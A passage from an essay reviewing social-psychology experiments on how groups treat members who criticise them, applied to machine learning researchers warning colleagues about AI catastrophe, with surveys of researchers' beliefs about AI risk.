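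Adelman and Verkuyten's Dutch experiments separate the two explanations in another way. In the last of them, 369 ethnically Dutch participants read about a man who had put up a poster blaming either the Dutch or refugees for the problems around receiving refugees. The man was either Dutch or a former refugee. Participants' average agreement with him, on a seven-point scale, was as follows:

| Who put up the poster | "The Dutch are the problem" | "Refugees are the problem" |
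|---|---|---|
| Dutch man | 3.47 | 2.98 |
| Former refugee | 2.75 | 3.35 |

Participants preferred whichever man was criticising his own group. If they were simply siding with their own, they should have preferred the Dutch man whichever poster he put up. They were also more willing to let the former refugee blame refugees than to let the Dutch man do so (4.66 against 4.16). How strongly participants identified as Dutch didn't change the main results.

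This seems to support the convention explanation, but identity still seems to play some part. In two of their Wyoming experiments, Thürmer and colleagues first had some students write about a value that mattered to their university. Taken together, the experiments indicate that this stopped students from spending extra time arguing with an outsider, as you would expect if they argued to protect the university's image. But only one of the two experiments showed a clear effect by itself, and the students still attacked the outsider more often.

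The results from China also fit the identity explanation. In the 2025 study, Chinese participants gave fewer tickets to outside critics of China than to inside critics, and the difference (*d* = 0.28) was larger than for Canadian and Japanese participants judging critics of their own countries (*d* = 0.17 and 0.11). When other countries were criticised, Canadian and Japanese participants still gave outside critics fewer tickets, but Chinese participants gave inside and outside critics almost the same number (*d* = 0.02).

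Thürmer and colleagues also asked participants how strongly they identified with their country and whether they thought it appropriate to criticise groups one doesn't belong to. Neither answer reliably predicted how much participants penalised outside critics of their own country. This is a problem for both explanations. If they were right, Canadians who identify strongly with Canada should mind a foreigner's criticism more than Canadians who don't, and those who see nothing wrong with criticising other countries should mind it less. Opinions about appropriateness did matter when the criticism was about another country, because participants who thought it acceptable to criticise other groups did not reliably penalise outside critics in that case.

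A simpler possibility is that people use membership to guess at the critic's motives. A member usually has a stake in the group's future, and an outsider might not. Bystanders can make the same guess without feeling loyal to anyone or believing in a rule. In Sutton and colleagues' research, the British participants' reactions depended on the critic's apparent motives, not on experience of Australia. The Dutch participants thought that the Dutch man who blamed refugees liked refugees less than the former refugee did, although the posters were identical. Thürmer's team is still testing whether people reject outside critics to protect the group or because they suspect malice, according to the University of Salzburg's *ISEai FWF Project*.

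If loyalty explains the effect, a machine learning researcher who warns about AI should have the greatest advantage over an outsider with the colleagues most attached to the field, who are probably also the hardest to persuade. If the effect comes from guesses about motives, the advantage should depend on what colleagues think the researcher wants. They might accept a warning from an outsider who clearly wished the field well, but not from a colleague who seemed to want attention or funding.

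### Both effects in the same data

This seems to contradict the black sheep effect, since groups can hardly be both kinder and harsher to their own critics. In *When group members dissent*, Reiman and Killoran (2022) looked for both effects at once in two preregistered studies of American Democrats and Republicans, with 637 and 647 participants. Participants read about a man called Robert C., who belonged either to their party or to the other one. He criticised one of the parties in the first study and insulted one in the second.

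In both studies, participants reacted more negatively to a member of their own party who attacked it than to a member of the other party who attacked the other party, which is the black sheep effect. They also reacted more negatively to attacks on their own party from members of the other party than from fellow members, which is the intergroup sensitivity effect.

The two effects are compatible because they compare the inside critic with different people. Suppose a machine learning researcher or a philosopher tells a group of machine learning researchers that one of the two fields is careless about the harm it could do. The ratings below are invented and show how much the listeners like the speaker, from 1 to 7.

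| Speaker | "Machine learning is careless about harm" | "Philosophy is careless about harm" |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researcher | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Philosopher | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The column about machine learning shows the intergroup sensitivity effect. The same criticism scores 3.5 when the researcher makes it and 2.5 when the philosopher does, so membership raises the score by one point.

The black sheep effect is the difference between the listeners' ratings of the researcher who criticises machine learning (3.5) and the philosopher who criticises philosophy (4.5). Both have turned on their own field, so they are equally deviant, but the listeners rate their own deviant a point lower. The philosopher who criticises machine learning isn't a suitable comparison, because philosophers have no rule against it. For the same reason, a dissenting researcher should be compared with a politician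 who accuses other politicians of endangering the public, not with one who warns about AI.

The diagonal changes two things at once, the speaker and the field under attack. We can separate them by going through the philosopher who criticises machine learning:

1. Start with the philosopher who criticises philosophy, at 4.5.
2. Keep the speaker but change the target to machine learning. The rating falls by 2.0, to 2.5, because the listeners dislike hearing their own field criticised.
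3. Keep the target but change the speaker to a machine learning researcher. The rating rises by 1.0, to 3.5, because the listeners give a colleague the benefit of the doubt.

The total is −2.0 + 1.0 = −1.0, which is the black sheep effect. It appears whenever people's dislike of hearing their own group criticised outweighs the credit they give a member. The listeners in this example resent what the researcher said, but they don't penalise her for being a member, and they would have resented the same criticism more from an outsider.

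Political parties probably exaggerate the diagonal gap, though, because a Democrat is likely to agree with a Republican who criticises the Republican party. Machine learning researchers have no comparable reason to enjoy an attack on philosophy.

The Dutch poster experiment allows a rough check, since its table has the same layout. Average agreement was 3.47 with the Dutch man who blamed the Dutch and 3.35 with the former refugee who blamed refugees. These scores are practically the same, whereas a black sheep effect should have made the Dutch man's lower. The effect might be easier to find in ratings of how much people liked the two men than in ratings of agreement.

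### Who should deliver a warning about AI?

Suppose a safety institute wants to warn machine learning researchers that their work could end in catastrophe, and can send either one of their colleagues or a philosopher to give the talk. The institute is choosing only the speaker, so the relevant ratings are the two in the machine learning column, 3.5 and 2.5. How the audience would treat a philosopher who criticised philosophy doesn't matter here, because the talk is about machine learning.

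The relevant evidence is on intergroup sensitivity, and it favours the colleague over the outsider even if the black sheep effect is real and large. The advantage in persuasion is probably small. Thürmer and colleagues put the effect on agreement at 0.22 across their five experiments on time spent arguing. In the three Dutch experiments, people agreed more with critics from their own group than with outside critics, by between 0.26 and 0.36. The colleague's technical knowledge could add to this advantage, since engineers would presumably want to know whether the speaker has ever trained a model.

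The subject of the criticism may matter too. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021), in *Don’t tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, asked people to recall being criticised at work for either their competence or their morals. Those who recalled criticism of their competence thought better of the critic's motives, felt more motivated to improve and more often said that they had changed their behaviour. These differences appeared whether or not the critic belonged to their group. People may remember milder incidents when asked about competence, so the studies don't prove that the subject of the criticism caused the differences. Still, "your safety tests miss dangerous behaviour" is probably easier for a laboratory's staff to accept than "you are gambling with people's lives", whoever says it.

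The researcher who would give the talk must instead decide whether to speak at all. The comparison that matters to her is with a colleague who keeps quiet, and neither effect includes that comparison. If the audience would rate a silent colleague at 5.5, speaking would lower her rating by two points, even though she would remain a better messenger than the philosopher.

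## When does a member who criticises the group lose the benefit of the doubt?

In the invented ratings above, the machine learning researcher who criticised her own field gained one point from the benefit of the doubt. If she loses that benefit, her colleagues will rate her at 2.5, the same as a philosopher who made the same criticism. Her membership would count against her only if they rated her below 2.5. In most experiments on when members lose their advantage, it shrank to roughly nothing. It became a penalty in few of them.

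The participants in these experiments were mostly students, or members of a nation or religion, so everything below about machine learning researchers is a prediction.

### When the group feels threatened

Members who criticise their group seem to lose the benefit of the doubt when the group is under threat. Adelman and Dasgupta (2018), in *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism*, found over three experiments that critics from inside the group were no more persuasive than outsiders when participants felt that their group was in danger. The results suggest that people normally assume a member who criticises the group wants it to improve, but become suspicious of her motives under threat.

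In their last experiment, Adelman and Dasgupta reminded participants how important dissent and free speech are, and this made the criticism more persuasive even though the threat was still high.

Machine learning researchers will probably give a colleague's warning less credit while a government is debating whether to restrict their work than when there is no such debate. Unfortunately for the colleague, journalists and politicians are most likely to ask for her opinion during these debates. A conference chair might restore some of the lost credit by briefly explaining at the start of the session why the field needs dissent.

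A warning of catastrophe may also be threatening in itself, since it reminds the audience that they could die. Khoo (2013), in *Mortality Salience and Reactions Toward Critical Ingroup and Outgroup Members*, studied how such reminders affect people's treatment of critics. The work draws on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the knowledge of death partly by clinging to groups that will outlive them. Students in Singapore wrote about either their own death or dental pain, and then read a criticism of their country or its universities. In the last of three experiments, the critic studied either at a Singaporean university or overseas, and complained either about trivial things such as campus food or about something more serious, such as teaching that rewards formulaic thinking. The students rated the critic on a seven-point scale:

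| Critic and complaint | After writing about dental pain | After writing about death |
|---|---|---|
| Member, trivial complaint | 4.42 | 3.34 |
| Outsider, trivial complaint | 3.36 | 4.25 |
| Member, serious complaint | 4.50 | 4.46 |
| Outsider, serious complaint | 4.49 | 4.20 |

Students who had been thinking about dental pain preferred a group member who made a trivial complaint to an outsider who made the same complaint, but students who had been thinking about death preferred the outsider. This is one of the few cases in which a critic was judged more harshly for belonging to the group, and it did not happen when students thought the complaint was reasonable.

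These results are shaky. The 84 students were divided among eight conditions, which leaves about ten in each. In Khoo's first experiment, the drop in the member's rating was not statistically significant (*p* = .10), and it appeared only when students read the criticism before learning who had written it. In 2022, a large multi-laboratory project called Many Labs 4 failed to reproduce one of the classic findings of terror management theory itself.

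If the effect is real, a researcher who tells her colleagues that AI may kill them could make them harsher on her, unless they find her argument sound. But colleagues usually know who is speaking before she starts, and in the first experiment, students who knew in advance who was speaking were no harsher on the member. The timing also differs, because Khoo's students filled in a mood questionnaire between writing about death and reading the criticism. According to the theory, people who are still consciously thinking about death defend themselves differently, for instance by telling themselves that it is a long way off. So people might first react to a talk on extinction by saying that the danger is decades away.

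### When there is a rival to fight

Conflict with another group may work differently from other threats. Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois (2010), in *United we stand*, asked Muslim Indonesians to read part of an interview in which either a Muslim or a Christian criticised Muslims. Beforehand, half of them read an article about intense conflict between Muslims and Christians in Indonesia, and the others read a neutral article. Those who had read about the conflict were more negative about the Muslim critic and the critic's comments, enough to remove the usual advantage over the Christian critic.

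However, the article about conflict didn't change how much participants agreed with the criticism or what they thought of the critic's motives. This doesn't fit well with Adelman and Dasgupta's explanation that the member loses her advantage because people suspect her motives. Perhaps people at odds with a rival can believe that a fellow member means well and still wish she would keep quiet, because the rival can use what she says. That would explain why Ariyanto and colleagues found more hostility without more suspicion, but they would have to measure worry about the rival directly to confirm it.

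For machine learning researchers, the obvious rival group would be a campaign to halt AI development. The prediction is that researchers who feel attacked by it will resent a colleague who repeats its arguments, but will find the arguments about as convincing as they otherwise would. If so, angry replies to her on social media would be a poor guide to how many colleagues she had persuaded.

### When outsiders are listening

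Most people have some sense that a group should settle its problems in private. *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) tested whether members punish a critic who speaks to outsiders instead. Across three experiments, participants thought outsiders were a less appropriate audience for criticism than fellow members. They also felt more negatively about criticism made in front of outsiders, thought it did more damage and rated the critic's personality lower, although not every experiment measured all of these.

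Criticising the group to outsiders lowered people's opinion of the critic more than their agreement with the criticism. In the third experiment, people who were moderately attached to the group agreed less with criticism made to outsiders than with criticism made internally, and felt less friendly towards the critic. Strongly attached people agreed equally in both cases, but felt friendlier towards the critic who spoke to outsiders. You would expect the most loyal members to mind most. They may have thought that someone willing to speak up in public must care a great deal about the group, but a single experiment is weak evidence for such a surprising result.

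*Keeping it to Ourselves* (2005), by Elder, Sutton and Douglas, compared critics from inside and outside the group. Members had their usual advantage when the critic spoke in private, but not when the critic clearly addressed a large public audience. A second experiment looked only at critics from inside the group and varied the size and makeup of the audience. Participants were more sensitive to the criticism and thought less of the speaker when the audience consisted of outsiders.

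A larger experiment complicates this. *Responding to Group-Directed Criticism* (Ma, 2019) tested when the black sheep effect appears and when the intergroup sensitivity effect does. The 457 American participants read a criticism of Americans by either "James Smith", an American, or "Zhang Wei", who was Chinese. The critic had posted it either in a closed Facebook group or on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network. He said either that Americans are obsessed with guns, which an earlier sample had rated accurate, or that Americans have no culture, which the same sample had rated inaccurate.

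The critic's nationality made no detectable difference to how constructive he seemed, whichever audience he chose, so Ma found neither effect. Participants thought the critic was more constructive when he made the accurate complaint, which was about guns. One of Ma's suggestions is that Zhang Wei may have seemed entitled to criticise because participants in the earlier sample didn't think the Chinese are obsessed with guns or lack a culture.

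Criticism on Weibo made participants more worried about the image of Americans abroad. But participants who worried more were less angry with the critic and more willing to act on the problem. Ma measured this worry but didn't manipulate it, so people who care about their country's image may simply be more inclined to fix its problems.

These experiments predict that a researcher who raises her fears at a laboratory meeting will get a better reception than one who raises the same fears on television. The second will mainly lose goodwill, though colleagues who are only moderately attached to the field may also agree with her less. The audience and her membership should both matter less if colleagues can check that she is right, for example when she says that a particular safety test is broken. Nobody can yet check a claim that AI might cause a catastrophe in ten years, so colleagues will have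 to judge it partly by who is speaking.

Outsiders can also help a dissenter. Khoo describes a 2007 study by Morton, Postmes and Jetten in which strongly attached members of a political group preferred a dissenter when the public agreed with the dissenter. A politician with popular opinions can win, which helps the whole group. By analogy, committed machine learning researchers might tolerate a colleague who shares a widespread public fear if they think she makes the field look responsible. The analogy is loose, though, because scientists don't need to win elections.

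### Does seniority protect a critic?

A member's history should matter as well as her audience. In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed that people earn idiosyncrasy credit, a tolerance for deviation, by conforming and contributing to the group. On this view, the group would tolerate an outrageous claim from a professor who has spent thirty years publishing good papers, reviewing other people's and training students, but not from a new doctoral student.

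In the two studies in *Responses to within‐group criticism* (Tarrant and Campbell, 2007), participants judged members who criticised the group more negatively if those members had previously broken one of its norms. In the first study, only participants who identified strongly with the group showed this pattern. In the second, the harsher judgments were partly explained by participants' beliefs that the comments violated the group's expectations and that the critic didn't identify much with the group.

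The norm-breakers didn't get a warm response when they praised the group either. So their past deviance seems to have damaged their standing generally, and the critics who had conformed may have avoided this damage without earning any special credit. If the same holds in machine learning, colleagues will listen more patiently to a researcher who has always published in the usual places and argued in the usual way than to one who has long attacked how the field works, even if both give the same warning.

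Experiments on rank seem to contradict Hollander. In three experiments published in 2010, Isabel Pinto and her colleagues found a black sheep effect when participants rated full members of the group, but not when they rated newcomers or marginal members who had lost their attachment to it. Psychologists would say that a full member represents the group, so her deviance damages its image more.

Pinto, Marques and colleagues (2016), in *Membership role and subjective group dynamics*, then tested whether it also matters who defends the norm. They asked students at two Portuguese universities to help choose representatives for a debate about the Bologna Process, a reform of European higher education. Each participant read about two students, both from the participant's own university or both from the other one. One held the popular view that students should band together to negotiate. The other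 said that students were too immature to take part in decisions and should do as the authorities decided. The students described had all been enrolled for three years, but the full members felt at home at the university and wanted to stay, while the marginal members didn't and wanted to leave.

In the second of two experiments, 113 participants gave the dissenting student these average ratings, where 7 is the most favourable:

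| Dissenter | Defender of the popular view | Dissenter from own university | Dissenter from other university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full member | Full member | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Full member | Marginal member | 4.41 | 4.10 |
| Marginal member | Full member | 3.65 | 3.56 |
| Marginal member | Marginal member | 3.46 | 3.72 |

A dissenting full member from the participants' own university got the lowest rating in the table when another full member defended the popular view, and the highest when only a marginal member did. Pinto and colleagues argue that a respected defender reassures people that the norm is sound, which makes it easier to reject the dissenter, and that people begin to doubt the norm without one.

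Participants' own opinions shifted the same way. When a full member at their own university dissented and a marginal member defended the popular view, agreement with that view fell from 6.43 to 5.36, and agreement with the dissenter's view rose from 1.71 to 2.57. When both students were full members, agreement with the popular view rose from 6.44 to 6.94. A full member was therefore the most persuasive dissenter when the popular view's defender was marginal, even though the group punishes the same kind of member most severely in another situation.

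The results deserve some scepticism. Each average in the table comes from 13 to 16 people, and small experiments often produce inflated estimates. The 0.90-point penalty in the top row is well over one standard deviation and about twice the pooled estimate for norm-breakers. Pinto and colleagues also excluded 41 participants, including 13 whose answers were unusually extreme and eight who liked the dissenting opinion at least as much as the popular one.

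Leite, Pinto and Marques, in *Do ambiguous normative ingroup members increase tolerance for deviants?*, report a similar result from 48 arts and architecture students in Porto. The students rated a dissenter from their own school at 3.94 when the other student supported the popular view without reservation, and at 5.11 when the other student supported it but said that their own school shouldn't take part. The experiment was tiny and came from an overlapping team, and the usual test of the black sheep effect, a comparison with a dissenter from the other school, narrowly missed statistical significance.

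Hollander and Pinto may both be right, because they mean different things by seniority. Pinto's full members were ordinary third-year students who liked their university. Nobody told participants that these students had done anything for it, so the students had little credit. A scientist with the reputation of Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern neural networks who have warned about AI, has much more. Pinto's experiments apply better to a competent mid-career researcher whom colleagues regard as one of their own.

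The prediction for her depends on who answers her criticism. If equally respected colleagues publicly defend the field, others will side with them and turn against her. If only people who are junior or already partly outside the field contradict her, she may be both tolerated and believed. Organisers of public debates tend to look for opponents of similar standing, which is fair to both speakers but would put her at the greatest disadvantage.

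The dissenting student in Pinto's experiments said that students couldn't be trusted with decisions and should leave them to the authorities. A researcher makes a similar claim about her colleagues when she says that laboratories can't regulate themselves and governments must step in, but not when she asks for more research on safety.

The rank of the person judging may matter too. Levine and Marques describe research by Stamkou and colleagues in which higher-ranking people more strongly preferred those who follow norms to those who break them. This held when rank was a lasting trait, but not when it was a temporary state. So laboratory heads may be less forgiving than their students, and they also have more say over who gets hired.

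### When a colleague refuses to take part

People can resent someone who refuses on principle to do something questionable, even if that person hasn't criticised anyone. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez showed this in 2008, and called such people moral rebels. In one of their studies, participants who had gone along with a racist task disliked a person who had refused to do it, but people who had only watched did not. Those who had complied assumed that the rebel would look down on them.

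Later work by O'Connor and Monin, which Levine and Marques summarise, separated a rebel's refusal to take part from the rebel's condemnation of the behaviour. Both affected how strongly others rejected the rebel. The key factor was the moral reproach people imagined from the rebel, even if they had never heard any.

The people who complied were protecting their opinion of themselves, not the group's reputation. The rebel threatened that opinion by showing them that they could have refused. Only someone in the same position can show this. A politician who has never had the chance to train a large model can't show it to an engineer, so this penalty for dissent falls mainly on insiders.

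A researcher who declines to work on more powerful models can be expected to irritate the colleagues who carry on, even if she declines politely. Resigning may have the same effect. The irritation should be strongest among people who had doubts about the same work but continued with it, and weak among theorists who never faced the choice. In the 2008 studies, participants who had first described a trait or value important to them did not reject the rebel. A researcher might therefore do better if she begins by sincerely acknowledging what her colleagues have done well.

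### Loyalty, self-interest and the critic's motives

How people explain a critic's behaviour may matter more than what the critic actually wants. According to the psychologist Dominic Packer's normative conflict model, committed members will break a norm if they think it harms the group, while uncommitted members are more likely to conform or drift away. The studies described earlier in *Loyal Deviance* support the claim about committed members. Levine and Marques report a further test by Dupuis, Packer and colleagues. Among people who disagreed with their group on a controversial issue, the most willing to dissent were those who identified strongly with the group and believed that its position threatened its vitality or existence.

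This fits many researchers who warn about AI fairly well, or at least fits how they describe themselves, since a catastrophe would presumably be bad for machine learning too. But their colleagues can't see their motives directly, and Trump supporters gave dissenting Republicans little credit for loyalty.

Labels may influence how people judge a critic's motives. Levine and Marques describe studies by Rios and Ingraffia of people who expose their group's misconduct. Participants were more likely to think that "whistle-blowers" acted out of moral concern and concern for the group than that "leakers" did, and so judged whistle-blowers more leniently. Participants who were themselves called whistle-blowers saw themselves as more moral, and were more willing to reveal negative information about the group, than those called leakers. So calling a researcher who publishes internal safety documents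 a whistle-blower or a leaker could affect both how her colleagues treat her and whether others follow her example.

A critic can also look sincere by arguing against her own interest. In a 1966 experiment, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he called for stronger courts than when he called for weaker ones. People discount a speaker who would benefit from being believed, and a criminal has little obvious to gain from stronger courts. This may be part of why members have an advantage as critics, since criticising your own group is usually against your interest.

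In theory, colleagues will find a warning more believable if the researcher loses money or status by giving it. If both say that an AI company ought to slow down, an employee with valuable shares in the company should be more convincing than the director of an institute that raises money to study AI risk. But it is often unclear whether a warning serves the researcher's own interests. Colleagues could suspect that an employee who calls her company's model dangerous is advertising how powerful it is, or that a retired professor with nothing to lose is enjoying the attention. Either suspicion would remove the extra credibility.

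### What happens when the critic leaves

The chat-room experiments described earlier found that people are especially harsh on a member of their own group who defects to a rival, but they didn't test whether anyone would listen to what the defector had to say. Hornsey and Imani tested this in their research on Australians. As Khoo recounts, one critic in the study was born in Australia but had moved to Britain and become a British citizen. Readers liked this critic less than an Australian who made the same comments, and thought the critic was less constructive.

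The former Australian presumably knew the country as well as most Australians do, but the critic no longer had a visible stake in its future. This fits the idea that people use membership to guess at motives. It also suggests that someone can lose the benefit of the doubt by leaving, even without joining anything as hostile as a rival team.

A researcher who leaves an AI company has usually left only one of her groups. Her former teammates may think of her as an ex-member, while researchers elsewhere still see her as a machine learning researcher who has changed jobs. She can therefore be expected to lose more credibility inside the company than in the rest of the field, though where she goes next should matter to both audiences. If she moves to a university and keeps publishing, most of the field should still treat her as a member. But if she joins a campaign against AI development, even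 people who never worked with her may decide she has changed sides.

She may still be better off leaving before she speaks, because an employer can't dismiss someone who has already left. These experiments didn't measure that risk, only what people thought of the critic and the criticism.

### When colleagues stop counting her as a member

A group can also stop seeing someone as a member even if that person wants to stay. Levine and Marques describe research by Ditrich and Sassenberg, which found that members wanted to exclude a severe deviant when they felt that the deviant had undermined what was essential to the group, weakening their own attachment to it. Members who wanted to leave the group themselves instead tended to feel that they had little control over the situation, because others seemed to accept the deviant's behaviour.

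By this reasoning, a researcher who says that the field should build powerful models more carefully is fairly likely to keep the benefit of the doubt, because she still wants the field to build them. One who says that nobody should build them rejects what many of her colleagues think the field is for, so they are more likely to decide that she no longer belongs. By the same reasoning, if her view became common, some of them would leave instead.

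Recategorisation, in which people stop seeing the critic as a member, could explain why members so often lose their advantage without being treated worse than outsiders. In the experiments on threat, conflict and public criticism, people treated the member roughly as they treated an outsider. But the same result would appear if people still saw the critic as a member and new suspicions happened to cancel out the benefit of the doubt they normally give members. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would need to ask participants whether the critic still belongs. Tarrant and Campbell's second study provides tentative evidence of recategorisation, since participants' doubts about how much the critic identified with the group helped explain their harsher judgments.

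What a recategorised researcher may lose depends on why colleagues trusted her. Adelman and Verkuyten's participants trusted internal critics partly because the critics seemed constructive and expert. Colleagues can easily change their minds about whether she is constructive. Her expertise is harder to deny if they use her methods and cite her papers, so the prediction is that they will doubt her intentions well before they doubt her competence. They may also say that she used to be a good scientist, which lets them keep using her papers while dismissing her warning.

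A critic can do a little to make her colleagues keep seeing her as a member. Kane and Rink, whose work Levine and Marques also summarise, studied newcomers who suggested a new strategy to a team. Teams were more receptive to those who used inclusive pronouns such as "we" than to those who used pronouns that set them apart, but only if the newcomers were going to stay. A researcher who tells a conference that "we don't know how to control these systems" should get a better hearing than one who says "you don't", provided her colleagues expect her to stay in the field.

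## Does warning of catastrophe break the norms of machine learning research?

In the pooled black sheep experiments, people judged members of their own group more harshly than outsiders only when the members had broken a norm. So a machine learning researcher who warns of catastrophe risks this penalty only if her field has a norm against what she did. People who expect her to be penalized tend to assume one of two norms. One is that researchers should be optimistic about AI, which she breaks by giving the warning. The other is that they should be open with their work, which she breaks when she asks colleagues to hold something back. She could easily break the first without breaking the second, for instance by publishing everything she knows about a danger.

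### What researchers say they believe

The survey that bears most directly on optimism is small. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. Field took the main objections to AI safety from Vael Gates's 42 interviews with AI experts, turned them into statements, and asked people how much they agreed with each. Some of the statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

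| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

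The 77% figure is the most useful here because it measures opinions about what researchers *should* do. In the New Zealand pandemic studies, people's views about what others should do predicted how harshly they judged rule-breakers. On this evidence, a researcher who worries about catastrophe is doing what most of her colleagues think she should.

But 77% and 43% add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These people might approve of a colleague who worries about the risks but still be dismissive when she gives a talk about them.

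The sample probably leans towards concern, since people who care about AI risk are more likely to answer a survey on it. On a five-point scale, industry staff agreed most that the risks are overstated (3.57), followed by academics (3.27) and safety researchers (1.57). These comparisons are also very rough, because there were apparently only seven safety researchers and 14 industry staff. Every safety average in the results is a multiple of 1/7, and every industry average is a multiple of 1/14.

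Many respondents had little contact with the research behind the warnings. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on. It is a basic part of the case for worrying, yet 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. A third knew equally little about the alignment problem itself, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people want.

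Field suggests that some scepticism comes from this unfamiliarity. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who think a subject is silly don't usually read up on it. Field gave respondents a short passage to read, which for some was an argument for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, but their opinions barely changed. Still, a colleague who dismisses a warning may be unfamiliar with the argument for it rather than enforcing a norm against making it.

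Older and larger surveys also found both hope and fear among researchers. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, about six months before ChatGPT's release. Of those who took a side, 87% expected the field to have a good effect on the world in the future. Yet 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and some others said they would have agreed with milder wording. Since 23% of respondents agreed with both statements, most of those who thought such a catastrophe plausible were also optimistic about the field's effect.

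*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

This survey has many critics. Scientific American reported on it under the headline *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) complain that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that AI Impacts, the project that ran the survey, focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about extinction or something similar in four wordings. Three gave a median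 of 5% and one gave 10%. This fairly answers the charge that one loaded question produced the result, though it doesn't show that anyone can forecast extinction. The quality of the forecasts hardly matters to the question of norms. Thousands of researchers were willing to estimate the probability of human extinction in a questionnaire, which they would be less likely to do if they all thought the subject absurd.

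O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own survey in the summer of 2024, asking people to name the one thing about AI that most worried them. They coded only 3% of the 4,260 usable responses as existential risk, and they take this as a corrective to the attention such risks get. But the two surveys asked different things. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is happening already. The coding also split related fears into separate categories: 4% of answers were about alignment and control, 2% about advanced AI, 1.6% about unspecified safety fears and 1% about humans losing their power. Even if no answer was counted twice, the five categories together would cover only about 12% of answers. So only a minority worried most about catastrophe, but more people did than the 3% figure suggests.

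The same survey supports the idea that researchers are optimistic on balance. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as about equal and 9% saw more risks. Researchers who see more benefits may still think the risks are large. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which the largest group, at 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21% were simply positive.

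These surveys are old by AI standards, and later ones suggest more alarm. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at universities and AI companies. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. In this study, however, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower bar than human extinction.

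*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. If the sample is roughly representative, researchers who hold this view are now in the majority.

Machine learning therefore doesn't seem to have a norm that researchers must believe AI is safe. Most researchers seem to expect AI to do more good than harm, and many of these optimists also think it could go horribly wrong. A researcher who says that AI could be wonderful and could also kill us is expressing a view that many of her colleagues would endorse in a survey.

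### Do researchers misjudge their colleagues?

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many members of a group privately hold a view but believe that most others don't. Members can then punish each other for voicing a view they share. Detecting this requires asking people both what they think and what they suppose their colleagues think. Michael and colleagues did so for every statement in their survey. Respondents guessed what percentage of the field would agree by choosing one of five 20-point ranges.

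| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Ethics can sometimes be at odds with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
| It is unethical to release a system that people can easily misuse | 59% | 57% |
| Language models could understand language | 51% | 49% |
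| Much research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| Better data and accuracy would solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

The row about other disciplines looks like textbook pluralistic ignorance. More than four in five researchers wanted the field to draw more on subjects such as linguistics, but they thought their colleagues were evenly divided. Only 11% picked the correct range. Someone who believed those guesses might leave an interdisciplinary project out of a grant application for fear that reviewers would dislike it, even though most would have liked it.

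However, some of these gaps would appear even if researchers had no false beliefs about each other. People who have no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle, so their average guess will be too low for popular views and too high for unpopular ones. Most of the table fits this pattern. The row on explainable models is better evidence of a real misunderstanding, because the true figure was 50% and the guesses were well below it.

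Researchers underestimated how optimistic their colleagues were. Of those who took a side, 89% said that NLP research had been good for the world so far, and the average guess at that share was more than 15 points too low. Uncertainty could explain part of this as well, but if researchers felt pressure to be optimistic, you would expect them to overestimate their colleagues' optimism. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in public discussion.

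Researchers also underestimated how critical their colleagues were of the field. About two thirds agreed that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points above the average guess. So a researcher who criticizes the quality of the field's work probably has more silent supporters than she thinks.

The same may not be true of a critic who warns of catastrophe. Respondents guessed about right on the two questions about AGI, where opinion was nearly evenly split, and Michael and colleagues don't single out the catastrophe question as one that people misjudged. Field found 77% support for being concerned, but didn't ask anybody to guess that figure. If researchers now think that only a third of their colleagues would agree, many will be keeping quiet for no good reason, but if they would guess 70%, their silence needs another explanation. Asking for that guess in the next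 survey could settle this.

### Exaggeration is a worse offence than pessimism

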